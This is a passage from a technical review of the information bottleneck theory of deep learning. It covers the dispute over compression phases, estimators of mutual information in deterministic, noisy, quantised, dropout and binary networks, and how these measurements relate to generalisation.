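A good network has to ignore inputs that are pure noise, so it may seem odd that a network can generalise well without compressing. Saxe and colleagues examined a task with such inputs, using another linear teacher and student. The teacher gave 70 of the 100 inputs a weight of zero. They measured the hidden layer's information about all the inputs, about the 30 relevant ones and about the 70 irrelevant ones.

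Total information showed no compression. Information about the relevant inputs rose strongly, while information about the irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell. The fall happened while the network was still fitting the relevant inputs, and no separate compression phase followed.

A single hidden unit with one relevant and one irrelevant input shows how the total can rise while one part falls. Suppose both inputs and the assumed noise have variance 1.

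| Weight on relevant input | Weight on irrelevant input | Total information | About the relevant input | About the irrelevant input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.79 bits | 0.29 bits | 0.29 bits |
| 3 | 1 | 1.73 bits | 1.23 bits | 0.07 bits |

The unit gives the irrelevant input the same weight in both rows. The stronger relevant signal makes the irrelevant one harder to detect. A network can also reduce the weight on the irrelevant input, but this measure can fall even if it doesn't.

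This experiment supports part of the intuition behind the bottleneck, since the network lost irrelevant information as it learned. But this did not show up in I(X;T), the quantity on which the input compression bound depends. Judged by I(X;T), the bound would have become looser during training, even as the network learned to ignore irrelevant inputs. The researchers could measure the irrelevant information separately only because they had designed the task and knew which inputs mattered.

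### The exchange on OpenReview

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied while the paper was still under review, on OpenReview, where ICLR publishes submissions and the discussion of them. They titled their reply "Data falsifying the claims of this ICLR submission all together" and asserted that the submission's authors "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly". They also presented a ReLU network that did show both phases. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) describe the exchange in *Information Bottleneck*.

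According to Lorenzen and colleagues, Saxe's group responded by using the kernel and nearest-neighbour estimates and still did not find the two phases. Lorenzen and colleagues see the dispute as evidence of a problem with how both sides approximated mutual information.

*Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* (2022) goes further. It describes the reply as a refutation of the binning method and reports both phases in a deeper ReLU network. A ReLU network that compresses refutes the claim that such networks never do, but it does not show that one set of bins is correct and another wrong, and it does not affect the explanation of the tanh result.

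Later work gave both sides some support. *Information Plane Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Matrix-Based Renyi's Entropy* (2019) cites a study by Noshad and colleagues that found compression regardless of activation function and criticised the estimator used in Saxe's paper. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found compression in some individual ReLU networks but no distinct phases in the average over 50 of them.

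Saxe and colleagues changed their wording as the dispute went on. In their first submission, as quoted in a November 2017 blog post, they wrote that their results "complicate the IB [information bottleneck] theory of deep learning". In the 2018 version, they wrote instead that the results "put in doubt the generality" of the theory as an explanation of generalisation.

The 2019 version reports the same experiments but puts more emphasis on how mutual information is measured. Its abstract attributes the three claims to the assumptions used to obtain a finite value for mutual information. In its discussion, the paper responds to the OpenReview criticism by arguing that the choice of noise or bins is separate from the accuracy of an estimator. Its main evidence is the linear networks, which did not compress even though their mutual information can be calculated exactly once the noise is chosen.

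In their 2018 discussion, Saxe and colleagues wrote that functions like ReLU "do not compress in general", which they softened in the 2019 version to "do not always compress". They also limited their doubts to ordinary deterministic networks. They suggested that the bottleneck could still lead to useful training methods for networks with built-in noise or whose activations can take only a few values, because the information in these networks is finite without any added assumption.

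Shwartz-Ziv kept the original account in his thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, submitted in June 2021. He still describes a fast fitting phase followed by slow compression, and credits the compression with bringing the layers to the theoretical limit.

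## What mutual information means in a deterministic network

An ordinary network has no randomness once its weights are fixed, so the exact value of I(X;T) is usually either infinite or a constant that training cannot change. Saxe and colleagues therefore had to choose bins or assume noise. An exact measurement would show no compression phase, so the fall that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported in 2017 must have been in some other quantity.

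### A constant for finite datasets, infinity for continuous inputs

Suppose X is equally likely to be any of N different inputs, and a layer gives each input its own activations. T then determines X, so

I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T) = log₂ N − 0 = log₂ N.

I(X;T) is 12 bits for the 4,096 patterns of the 2017 experiment and 13.3 bits for 10,000 images. It does not depend on the weights, so it is the same for a random network, a well-trained one and one that has overfitted. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy point out that I(T;Y) is constant too, because T retains all the information in X about the label. The exact quantities therefore show neither a compression phase nor a fitting phase.

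The calculation assumes that no two inputs produce exactly the same activations. With a strictly increasing activation function such as tanh, a unit gives two inputs the same output only if their weighted sums are equal. For two different inputs, the weights must satisfy an exact equation for this to happen, and they almost never do. Even a layer with one unit will usually give every input in a dataset a different output, though the differences may be tiny. A ReLU layer can more easily give different inputs the same activations, since its units output zero for all negative sums.

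With continuous inputs, the mutual information I(X;T) is usually infinite. For example, let X be drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and let T = X/2. Knowing which of k equal intervals contains T gives log₂ k bits about X, and k has no upper limit. The same is true for T = X/200. Amjad and Geiger (2018) proved in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* that I(X;T) is infinite for almost every choice of weights if the input distribution has a continuous part and the activation function is tanh, a sigmoid or leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative sums instead of setting them to zero. Step functions and ordinary ReLU can give finite values in some cases.

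These values make the input compression bound useless. If X ranges over only the n training examples, 2^I(X;T) equals n, and the limit on the generalisation gap is about √(n/(2n)), or 71 percentage points. This limit stays the same as n grows, so its power-law exponent is zero. If X ranges over all possible inputs, I(X;T) is larger still. The bound can explain a falling learning curve only if T is coarser than the layer's exact activations.

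### Noise in every layer

*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) makes the mutual information finite by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the output of every hidden unit and passing the noisy values on to the next layer. The noise is part of the network's operation, so I(X;T) depends on the weights and the data processing inequality holds.

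A little noise hardly affects performance. On 10,000 MNIST images, a convolutional network made about 50 errors without noise, 51 with σ = 0.1, 86 with σ = 0.2 and 2,200 with σ = 0.5. At low noise levels, its internal representations also resembled those of the noiseless network.

With noise, the information in a single tanh unit can rise and then fall, as it did with bins. Goldfeld and colleagues trained such a unit on four inputs, −3, −1, 1 and 3, and only the input 3 had label 1. The weight w grew from zero, and the bias settled near −2.3w, which puts the boundary between the classes at 2.3. Calculating the information for several weights gives the following values.

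| Weight w | I(X;T) without noise | I(X;T) with σ = 0.01 | Inputs that the noise makes indistinguishable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits | all four |
| 0.3 | 2 bits | 2.0 bits | none |
| 1 | 2 bits | 1.5 bits | −3 and −1 |
| 3 | 2 bits | 0.8 bits | −3, −1 and 1 |

At w = 3, the noisy unit has saturated and merged the three inputs that share a label, so it holds 0.81 bits, the entropy of the label. Without noise, the information stays at 2 bits for every nonzero weight. With much larger noise, those three inputs are indistinguishable at any weight, so the information only rises as the weight grows. Whether this unit has a compression phase therefore depends on the noise level σ.

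### Measuring the information in noisy networks

For larger networks, Goldfeld and colleagues used the formula I(X;T) = h(T) − h(T|X), where h is differential entropy, the counterpart of entropy for continuous variables. They estimated it as follows:

1. Run m inputs through the network, and record the layer's activations just before its own noise enters.
2. Centre a Gaussian with standard deviation σ on each recorded point. The average of these Gaussians approximates the distribution of T.
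3. Run one input through the network m times, with fresh noise in the earlier layers, to approximate the distribution of T for that input. Repeat this for every input.
4. Calculate the entropies of these distributions by random sampling, and subtract the average of those from step 3 from the one from step 2.

They proved that, for a layer of d units with activations between −1 and 1, the average error is at most

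[8c^d + d · log(1 + 1/σ²)] / (4√m),

where c is a constant. The error falls as m^(−1/2), but the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the width of the layer. Goldfeld and colleagues had shown in earlier work that no estimator can avoid this growth. Even for the small 2017 network, guaranteeing an error below 0.8 nats (1.2 bits) would have taken 4 billion samples. They used 4 million after checking that more did not change the results.

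With tanh units and σ = 0.005, this network reached 97% test accuracy, and I(X;T) rose and then fell. In the three-unit fifth layer, I(X;T) rose until about epoch 28 as the activations spread out. It fell from about epoch 80 as the activations formed clusters, mostly of inputs with the same label. Saturation later pushed these clusters into opposite corners of a cube.

Goldfeld and colleagues then added a penalty that kept the weight matrices close to orthonormal, which prevented most units from saturating. The clusters and the compression both disappeared, and accuracy was 98%. Without the penalty, test loss began to rise at about epoch 3,200 while the fourth and fifth layers were still compressing. The penalty may have improved generalisation in other ways, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of compression. It does show that a network can do slightly better without compressing,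 in a setting where the mutual information is finite and the estimator has a known error bound.

Clustering also had causes other than saturation. A linear version of the network compressed, though its accuracy was only 89%. A tiny leaky-ReLU network with hand-picked starting weights also compressed, but the ReLU version of the 2017 network again showed almost no compression.

### What binned entropy measures

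In a deterministic network, the binned information is the entropy of the bins. Goldfeld and colleagues found that in the noisy networks this entropy rose and fell with I(X;T), although the values differed. They concluded that the 2017 experiment had tracked the clustering of activations, which was a real change in the network but involved no loss of information.

The mutual information estimated by binning depends on the size of the bins relative to the clusters. Bernhard Geiger's review *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* illustrates this with 512 inputs in four equally common classes, each forming a cluster in a layer with two units.

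| Bin size | Estimated I(X;T) | Estimated I(T;Y) |
|---|---|---|
| Larger than the gaps between clusters | about 0 bits | about 0 bits |
| Between the size of a cluster and the gaps | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Smaller than the gaps between single points | 9 bits | 2 bits |

All three rows can describe the same activations. Shrinking every activation has the same effect as enlarging the bins, so the estimate may fall either because clusters have formed or because the whole layer's activations have shrunk.

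Binned entropy can also miss clustering. In Goldfeld and colleagues' MNIST network, it stayed close to its maximum of 13.3 bits in every layer and at every epoch, even with only two bins per unit, because wide layers have so many combinations of bins. Distances between activations revealed more. After one epoch, images of the same digit were clearly closer together than images of different digits in the last two layers, but not in the first two.

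### When the label is a function of the input

The difficulties so far concern I(X;T) in a particular network. In *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018) found others in the bottleneck problem itself. These arise when each input has exactly one correct label, as in most classification datasets, even if T is random and the information is finite.

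I(T;Y) cannot exceed I(X;T) or H(Y). If Y is a function of X, the best representations reach the lower of these two limits, so the curve on the information plane rises with slope 1 until I(X;T) = I(T;Y) = H(Y) and is flat from there on.

The usual objective, I(X;T) − β I(T;Y), cannot trace this curve. For any β above 1, it satisfies

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y) ≥ (1 − β) I(T;Y) ≥ (1 − β) H(Y),

and only the corner makes both steps equalities. For β below 1, the best representation is a constant. At β = 1, every point on the rising line is equally good. Varying β therefore yields a constant or the corner but does not select any point between them.

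Kolchinsky and colleagues proposed maximising I(T;Y) − γ I(X;T)² instead. On the rising line, I(X;T) and I(T;Y) have the same value r, and r − γr² is largest at r = 1/(2γ), so different values of γ select different points. They tested both objectives on MNIST, using a noisy two-unit layer as T. Maximising the usual objective gave only an uncompressed representation, the corner solution and a constant representation. Maximising the squared version gave solutions with ten, six, three and one clusters.

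Points on the curve need not be useful representations. For example, T could be the correct label with probability α and blank otherwise. It would then hold α·H(Y) bits about the input and the same amount about the label, which is optimal, but it would compress only by sometimes ignoring the input. The clusters on MNIST were not much more meaningful. One solution with three clusters put 1 in the first, 7 in the second and the other eight digits in the third, and other runs grouped the digits differently. Because the digits are almost equally common, grouping similar ones has little advantage under the objective.

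The third caveat is that if a network classifies every input correctly, all its layers must hold the full H(Y) bits about the label, so they can differ only in how much they compress. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had described later layers as losing some label information in exchange for greater compression. All three caveats hold approximately when labels are slightly noisy, as they were in the 2017 task.

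Deterministic labels also limit what perfect compression could explain about learning curves. Under perfect compression, I(X;T) is 1 bit for every task with two equally common labels, however hard the task is. The input compression bound is then the same function of n for all these tasks, with exponent 1/2. Differences between measured exponents would have to come from information that networks fail to discard, or from something else.

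### The bottleneck as a training objective

Amjad and Geiger showed that training a deterministic network to minimise the bottleneck objective directly is an ill-posed problem. With continuous inputs, the objective is infinite for almost all weights, so it cannot be used to rank them. With a finite dataset, the objective changes only when the network starts or stops mapping two inputs to the same representation. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot use it to update the weights.

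The objective also does not measure how easy a representation is to use. Amjad and Geiger give an example with inputs from four separate regions, two for each class. One network's outputs lie below 1/2 for one class and above it for the other, while a second network's outputs leave the classes interleaved. Both networks get the same score, although only the first allows a simple decision. If T is instead the output thresholded at 1/2, it holds 1 bit about the input in both networks, but 1 bit about the label in the first and none in the second. Mutual information does not measure robustness either, since two networks can agree on all the inputs that occur and respond very differently to slightly distorted ones.

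Adding noise solves some of these problems, as does including the decision rule or replacing the objective with a better-behaved one. Amjad and Geiger attribute the success of bottleneck-inspired training methods to such changes rather than to the bottleneck principle. Ordinary training on cross-entropy loss avoids the difficulty because its objective does not contain I(X;T).

### Networks that keep the whole input

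A defender of compression might reply that a network that is one-to-one in theory may still lose information in practice, if the differences between activations are too small for later layers to use. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018) tested whether such losses are necessary by building i-RevNet, an image classifier whose input can be recovered from its last convolutional layer.

Each block of the i-RevNet splits its input into two halves, a and b, and computes

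a′ = b and b′ = a + F(b),

where F is a small convolutional network. To reverse the step, one reads b from a′, computes F(b) again and subtracts it from b′. F itself need not be reversible. Where ordinary networks reduce an image's resolution by throwing values away, the i-RevNet rearranges neighbouring pixels into extra channels.

Jacobsen and colleagues trained two versions of their network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The one-to-one version pads the input with zeros to make the layers wider. Each image has its own representation, but some possible activations correspond to no image. The fully invertible version keeps the number of values constant.

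| Network | Images with first guess wrong | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet (ordinary) | 24.7% | 26 million |
| RevNet (partly reversible) | 25.2% | 28 million |
| i-RevNet, one-to-one | 24.7% | 181 million |
| i-RevNet, fully invertible | 26.7% | 29 million |

The inverse also works in practice. Images reconstructed from the last convolutional layer of the fully invertible version differed from the originals by about 3 parts in a million. Its deeper layers still grouped images by class better than its earlier ones, as the ResNet's did. On a subset of 100 classes, simple classifiers were more accurate on deeper layers. About 200 directions of the final representation were enough for nearly full accuracy, so the network had made irrelevant variation small without removing it.

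Information is lost only after the last convolutional layer, when the network averages its features over the image and computes a score for each class. But every classifier has to discard information in a similar way, whether or not it generalises, because with 1,000 classes the predicted class holds at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, of information about the image.

These results refute the claim that hidden layers must discard information for a network to generalise well, but leave open whether discarding it helps. The one-to-one version needed about seven times as many parameters to match the ResNet, and the fully invertible version was 2 points worse, though Jacobsen and colleagues thought further tuning would probably narrow the gap. The experiments also used a single training-set size. Comparing the learning curves of invertible and ordinary networks would test more directly whether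 compression affects the exponent.

*Invertible Residual Networks* (2018) reports competitive accuracy for another provably invertible design. It also reports that inputs could be reconstructed from ordinary ResNets trained on MNIST, but not from those trained on the CIFAR photographs. The CIFAR failure is compatible with the earlier argument about finite datasets, because a network can give every image in a dataset a different representation without being invertible on every possible image.

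*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves a similar property for transformer language models, which almost surely give different prompts different internal representations after any finite amount of training. This holds even though individual components, such as the normalisation of each layer's values, are not one-to-one. The exact I(X;T) therefore equals the entropy of the prompts, however well the model predicts text.

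### Estimating large amounts of information

Even when mutual information is finite, samples may not reveal its size. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) studied methods that compute a lower bound on mutual information from N samples and are correct at least 99% of the time for every possible distribution. They proved that when N is at least 50, the bound from any such method is almost always at most 2 ln N + 5 nats. With 10,000 samples, that is about 34 bits. Certifying 100 bits would take about 10^14 samples.

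The reason is similar to the birthday problem. If all N samples are different, they could come from a source with unlimited values, or from one with some large multiple of N² equally likely values, where repeats are also improbable. A safe estimate cannot exceed the entropy of the second source, which is little more than 2 ln N nats. The sample size must therefore grow exponentially with the information, as *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) also concludes.

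The result applies to guarantees that hold for every distribution. Goldfeld and colleagues could bound their error because they knew the exact form of the noise, but they still needed narrow layers. McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating two entropies separately and subtracting one from the other. This can give realistic values when the mutual information is large, but the estimate is not guaranteed to be either an upper or a lower bound. They also found an error in the proof that MINE, a popular neural-network estimator, needs relatively few samples.

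A generalisation guarantee requires an upper bound on I(X;T), which is even harder to obtain. Inputs too rare to appear in the sample can add any amount of entropy, so no sample can rule out a large I(X;T) without further assumptions.

Estimating entropy from observed frequencies fails much sooner. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, show that the estimate levels off at log₂ N, where N is the number of samples, once nearly every sample has its own pattern. By their criterion, 10,000 images give reliable estimates only for layers of up to about ten binary units. For that many images, log₂ N is about 13.3 bits, so an estimate near that value may be correct or far too low.

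### Twenty studies of the information plane

Geiger's review compares 20 studies that tracked networks on the information plane. Six found compression, nine had mixed results and five found none. Six of the 20 argued against a causal link between compression and generalisation, and Geiger judged the evidence against such a link more convincing than the evidence for it.

Many of the conflicts may be only apparent, because the studies measured different things. Three studies that used neural networks to estimate information show how much the results can vary:

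- One found compression in deep layers from the first epoch.
- Another found it at the end of training, and more strongly in early layers.
- The third found it only with weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small.

Some estimates were also wrong. One study estimated that the last layer of an MNIST classifier held about 1 bit of information about the label, although the classifier was 96.93% accurate. By Fano's inequality, which relates accuracy to information, the last layer of a ten-class classifier that accurate must hold at least 3 bits.

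Geiger concluded that most reported compression is compatible with a geometric explanation, in which activations form clusters or shrink towards one another. Convolutional layers generally kept the images in a dataset distinct throughout training. He did not find geometric compression necessary for good generalisation, since one of Goldfeld and colleagues' networks classified very well without it. He thought clustering by class might plausibly be sufficient for good classification, however.

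Shwartz-Ziv and Alex Alemi studied ensembles of infinitely wide networks, in which the information is finite. They found no compression phase, but on one task overfitting coincided with a rise in I(X;T) and a fall in I(T;Y), a result closer to the original intuition. Geiger still considers the information plane useful as a compact picture of a layer's geometry, provided readers know how researchers estimated the information.

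### The defence from finite precision and noise

*A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications* explains that Tishby and his co-authors obtained finite mutual information by treating the inputs as a finite set and sorting the activations into bins. In his thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Shwartz-Ziv presents Goldfeld and colleagues' work as clarifying the geometry of compression rather than refuting it. On this view, real computers have finite precision and useful representations tolerate small errors, so coarse-grained mutual information is the meaningful quantity.

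Finite precision makes the information finite, but not small. Ten units stored as 32-bit numbers can take up to 2^320 combinations of values, and only 2^12 are needed to separate the 4,096 patterns. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (Qi, 2026) assumes a finite set of inputs and derives bounds on generalisation that depend partly on the information lost in irreversible layers. That assumption does not create compression either, because a layer that is one-to-one on those inputs loses no information about them.

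Tolerance to noise is a better argument. Goldfeld and colleagues' MNIST network was about as accurate with noise of σ = 0.1 as without it, so it did not rely on very fine differences between activations. If rounding a layer's activations leaves a network's predictions unchanged, a bound for the rounded network also covers the original. But the bound is only useful if the rounded layer holds little information, and it often doesn't. In the same MNIST network, two bins per unit still separated nearly all of the 10,000 validation images, which takes about 13.3 bits. With that much information and MNIST's 60,000 training images, even the two-label version of the input compression bound allows a gap of 29 percentage points between training and test error, while the network's error was about 0.5%.

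Defending the theory with a coarse-grained quantity also gives up properties that made the exact I(X;T) appealing as a common measure for different networks. Reversible changes to the activations can alter the coarse-grained quantity, and it need not obey the data processing inequality unless the noise or rounding is part of the network. Anyone who claims that compression explains generalisation then has to specify a resolution and justify it independently of the result. This choice doesn't arise for networks whose units have only a few possible values, such as binary networks, because their design sets the resolution.

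## Experiments in which the information is finite and can be measured

Later studies tried to remove the arbitrary choice of bins or limit its effect. Some calculate I(X;T) from a formula or match the resolution to each layer. Others use networks whose noise or limited precision keeps the information finite. Goldfeld and colleagues did this in 2018 with noisy networks and found that the networks compressed when their activations formed clusters. Several studies also compare compression with accuracy on new data.

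### A formula for wide networks

In *Entropy and mutual information in models of deep neural networks* (2018), Gabrié, Manoel and colleagues calculated the entropy of wide layers with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics. The method replaces sampling with an optimisation over a few numbers per layer. Its formula assumes that the weight matrices of different layers are independent and have no preferred directions. They proved the formula for two layers with Gaussian random weights, but for other networks it is a conjecture, which they checked against exact results for linear networks.

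Ordinary training would break the assumption about the weights. Any weight matrix is the product of a rotation, a set of stretching factors and another rotation, so Gabrié and colleagues chose the rotations at random, kept them fixed and trained only the stretching factors. This gives a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs 1,000 adjustable weights instead of a million. The networks had no noise, but the calculation assumed Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.00001 to keep the information finite.

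In the main experiment, 100 hidden numbers generated each input of 500 numbers. The label was the sign of one of the hidden numbers, so the other 99 were irrelevant to the label. One network used ReLU in two of its four hidden layers, and another used hardtanh, a version of tanh made of straight line segments. I(X;T) fell in every hidden layer of both networks, after at most a short rise. Their best test accuracies were 99.1% and 99.6%.

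ReLU networks can therefore compress even when their activations are not binned. But the assumed noise has a fixed scale, so I(X;T) can also fall because all of a layer's activations shrink.

Gabrié and colleagues found no clear link between compression and generalisation. In the hardtanh network, two layers did not compress at first, yet test accuracy did not lag behind training accuracy. In a linear network trained on a different task, I(X;T) rose throughout, and the best test loss (0.0048) was about 1% above the best training loss.

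### Bins that follow the activations

Saxe and colleagues used one set of bins for a whole training run, so a ReLU layer could seem to gain information merely because its activations grew. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* removes this effect by choosing new bins for each layer at each epoch, so that every bin contains the same number of distinct activation values. Doubling all the activations then doesn't change the estimate. A second estimator, which scales the assumed noise to the layer's largest activation, gave similar results.

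The researchers trained small networks on 80% of the patterns from the 2017 task, with 50 sets of starting weights for each activation function. In some ReLU networks, hidden layers compressed first and then gained information, while in others I(X;T) only rose or hardly moved. These differences mostly cancelled out in the average. The average did fall for ELU, Swish and a centred version of softplus, which, like ReLU, have no upper limit.

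Tanh networks still compressed the most. These bins depend only on the order of the activations, so saturation lowers the estimate only where the computer rounds different values to the same number. Saturation therefore explains less of this result than it did with fixed bins.

Adding weight decay made ReLU networks compress late in training, and their test accuracy kept rising instead of falling from overfitting. This fits Tishby's theory, but weight decay also restricts the weights directly, so it could have caused the compression and improved the accuracy separately. Across individual networks, the amount of compression in the hidden layers did not correlate significantly with accuracy.

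Compression in the output layer did correlate with accuracy. This may be only weak evidence about hidden representations, because an output layer holds little information when the network gives nearly the same confident answer to every input in a class.

### Networks with 256 activation levels

Lorenzen and colleagues built the resolution into the network. During training, their quantised networks round every activation to one of 256 levels and pass only the rounded value to the next layer. The levels cover the range between the layer's smallest and largest activations in the current epoch, so they also adjust to the scale of the activations. These networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones.

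On the 2017 task, the output layer first gained and then lost information about the input, whether the hidden layers used tanh or ReLU. With tanh, the last hidden layer also compressed, while I(X;T) in the earlier hidden layers stayed high and almost constant. No hidden layer compressed with ReLU. Lorenzen and colleagues concluded that binning had not created the 2017 result, but agreed with the critics that some networks have no compression phase.

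With only 16 levels, the plots looked more like those from 2017, but the networks fitted the data less well. So coarse bins had probably left out distinctions that the original networks used.

The researchers also trained ReLU networks on the MNIST digits. A network with hidden layers of 16, 8, 4 and 2 units compressed slightly about halfway through training and reached about 90% accuracy. Networks without such a narrow layer reached about 95% or more. In the most expressive of these, I(X;T) in the hidden layers stayed near its maximum. The networks that compressed less were more accurate, but they also had more capacity.

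Nothnagel and Geiger object that a layer of eight such units has about 10^19 possible states, so a reliable estimate would need about 10^35 samples. This is a fair criticism of the MNIST results, where the images are a sample from a much larger population. It does not affect the results for the 2017 task, because Lorenzen and colleagues ran all 4,096 possible input patterns through the network.

### Noise from dropout

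Dropout is a common training method that multiplies each unit's output by random noise. In its usual form the noise is 0 or 1, so that some units switch off at random. Adilova, Geiger and Fischer (2023), in *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks*, proved that this does not make I(X;T) finite when the inputs are continuous:

1. In a network with N units, the pattern of units that are on or off has at most N bits of entropy.
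2. Revealing this pattern to an observer therefore adds at most N bits to I(X;T).
3. With some probability all the units stay on. The network is then deterministic, and its layers hold infinite information.
4. The average over all patterns is therefore infinite, and it remains infinite after one subtracts N bits.

Multiplying each activation by continuous noise, such as Gaussian noise with a mean of 1, makes the information finite under mild conditions. Because the noise is proportional to the activation, rescaling a whole layer leaves I(X;T) unchanged. Developers use this kind of dropout but normally turn it off after training, so the measurement describes the network only during training.

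Adilova and colleagues measured I(X;T) at the first dropout layer of three networks: a small convolutional network (99% accuracy) and a fully connected network (97%) on MNIST, and a ResNet18 (94%) on the CIFAR-10 photographs. I(X;T) fell clearly in all three. Binning showed no compression in the same networks, although the usual worry is that binning creates the appearance of compression.

Another experiment on CIFAR-10 used a type of dropout that penalises an estimate of I(X;T) during training. A strong penalty reduced the information but raised the test error by 5% and the training error by 10%. The researchers also tried one of the penalty settings on a network with a quarter of the filters. At that setting, the smaller network did not compress at all, and its information rose during training until it reached the same level as in the larger network.

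The estimates of I(X;T) were often orders of magnitude larger than those of I(T;Y), which cannot exceed 3.3 bits with ten classes. Ten times that maximum is 33 bits, and the input compression bound is uninformative above about 17 bits for 60,000 training images. The networks may have compressed, but not nearly enough for the bound to explain their small generalisation gaps. Adilova and colleagues consider a link between compression and generalisation questionable if their estimates are accurate, but they did not test the link directly.

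In *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression*, Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues (2023) estimated mutual information at every layer of a five-layer convolutional network on MNIST, adding a little dropout noise after each layer. To make estimation feasible, they summarised each image and each layer's output by four numbers. The method worked well on artificial images whose mutual information they knew. However, MNIST images vary in about 12 or 13 dimensions, and they proved that such a summary can lose any amount of information.

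In these experiments, I(X;T) rose and fell slightly several times, in a pattern that differed between layers, but there was no long compression phase. The first fall began when the training loss started to drop faster. In the 2017 account, compression begins only after most of the drop in loss.

### 375 binary networks

A binary unit has two possible outputs, so a layer of d units holds at most d bits. Raj, Nayak and Kalyani (2020), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics of Binary Neural Networks via Information Bottleneck*, studied networks with binary weights and activations. On the 2017 task they saw no separate compression phase. On MNIST, I(X;T) fell from the start of training. They suggested that binary networks have too little capacity to store details of individual examples, so they have to generalise from the beginning. In support of this, a binary network failed to memorise MNIST images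 with shuffled labels, while an ordinary network succeeded.

Some of their MNIST layers had 20 units, so about a million patterns were possible. Nothnagel and Geiger point out that 60,000 images are too few to reliably estimate the entropy of such a layer. In their own study, published in May 2026, they concentrated on layers of at most ten units, their limit for 10,000 images. The limit was seven units for the roughly 800 held-out patterns of the 2017 task.

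They trained 125 network configurations three times each on the 2017 task, MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. The configurations differed in architecture, layer width and the strength of weight decay. The fully connected hidden layers had binary activations but non-binary weights. They measured compression as the percentage drop in I(X;T) from its peak to its average over the last 50 epochs. The drop was at least 25% in a large majority of the experiments.

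This measure counts any overall fall, even if the information is rising again when training ends. In the examples that Nothnagel and Geiger plot in detail, the information peaked at the first epoch. They suggest that random starting weights give binary layers random, varied patterns, whereas an ordinary network starts with small activations that fill only a few bins. The early rise in I(X;T) in the 2017 plots may therefore partly reflect growing activations.

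Compression could accompany quite different results:

- **MNIST, 96.8% accuracy.** The last hidden layer ended with slightly more than log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, which suggests that it had roughly one pattern for each digit.
- **FashionMNIST, 83.0% accuracy.** The last hidden layer compressed for a while, but then its information rose towards that of the layer before it. By the end it did little more than relabel that layer's patterns.
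- **CIFAR-10, 53.3% accuracy.** I(X;T) fell quickly, before the layer had gained much information about the label.

The MNIST network came close to the ideal bottleneck representation. With ten patterns, ten labels and 60,000 training images, the counting argument behind the input compression bound would limit its generalisation gap to 1.5 percentage points. But that guarantee applies only if the encoder is fixed in advance, and this network learned its encoder from the training images.

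Nothnagel and Geiger then calculated rank correlations between the final I(X;T) and accuracy on held-out data. A negative value means that networks with more compressed representations tended to be more accurate. The table omits two layers that were too wide for reliable estimates.

| Networks | What differed between them | Correlation of I(X;T) with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected with a 1,024-unit first layer | Weight decay | −0.76 (MNIST), −0.36 (FashionMNIST) |
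| LeNet5, a convolutional network | Weight decay | −0.57 (MNIST), −0.29* (FashionMNIST), −0.64 (CIFAR-10) |
| Smaller LeNet5 | Weight decay | −0.26* (CIFAR-10) |
| Small fully connected, last hidden layer | Weight decay | 0.38 (MNIST), 0.77 (FashionMNIST) |
| Small fully connected, second-to-last hidden layer | Weight decay | −0.08* (MNIST), 0.57 (FashionMNIST) |
| Network for the 2017 task, last two hidden layers | Weight decay | 0.55 and 0.50 |
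| Fully connected with one layer of 2 to 10 units | Width of that layer | 0.60 to 0.86 (four comparisons) |
| LeNet5 with different layer widths | Widths | 0.49 (CIFAR-10) |

\* Not statistically significant.

Of all 19 correlations, including the two omitted here, 12 were significantly positive and four were significantly negative. But the positive ones overstate the case against compression. A layer of two binary units can pass on only four patterns, so a network with such a layer cannot tell ten classes apart, and the layer's width explains both the low information and the low accuracy. Without the comparisons between different widths and the two unreliable layers, five correlations are significantly positive, four are significantly negative and three are not significant.

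The sign of the correlation seems to depend on network capacity. All the correlations for the larger networks were negative, and nearly all of those for the small ones were positive. Nothnagel and Geiger similarly suggest that the effect depends on how well a network can solve its task. A network that already fits its data well can lose irrelevant detail without harm, but one that underfits may have low I(X;T) because it has lost information about the label.

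Weight decay does not always compress, either. In the network with the correlation of −0.76, stronger weight decay increased I(X;T) and reduced accuracy, which Nothnagel and Geiger found surprising.

These correlations concern accuracy rather than the generalisation gap, so even the positive ones do not contradict the input compression bound.

### Recovering a layer's input

Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, a study from October 2026, examined much larger networks by asking how much of each layer's own input can be reconstructed from its output. They tested nine image classifiers trained on ImageNet and four trained on CIFAR photographs, using the following procedure for each convolutional layer:

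1. Take one small patch of the layer's input from each of 40,000 images. A patch is the area that the layer's filters read at one position.
2. Calculate the layer's output at that position.
3. Fit a linear decoder that reconstructs the patch from the output.
4. On 8,000 other images, measure R², the share of the variation in the patches that the decoder reproduces.
5. Repeat the process with random weights in that layer, but with the same input patches.

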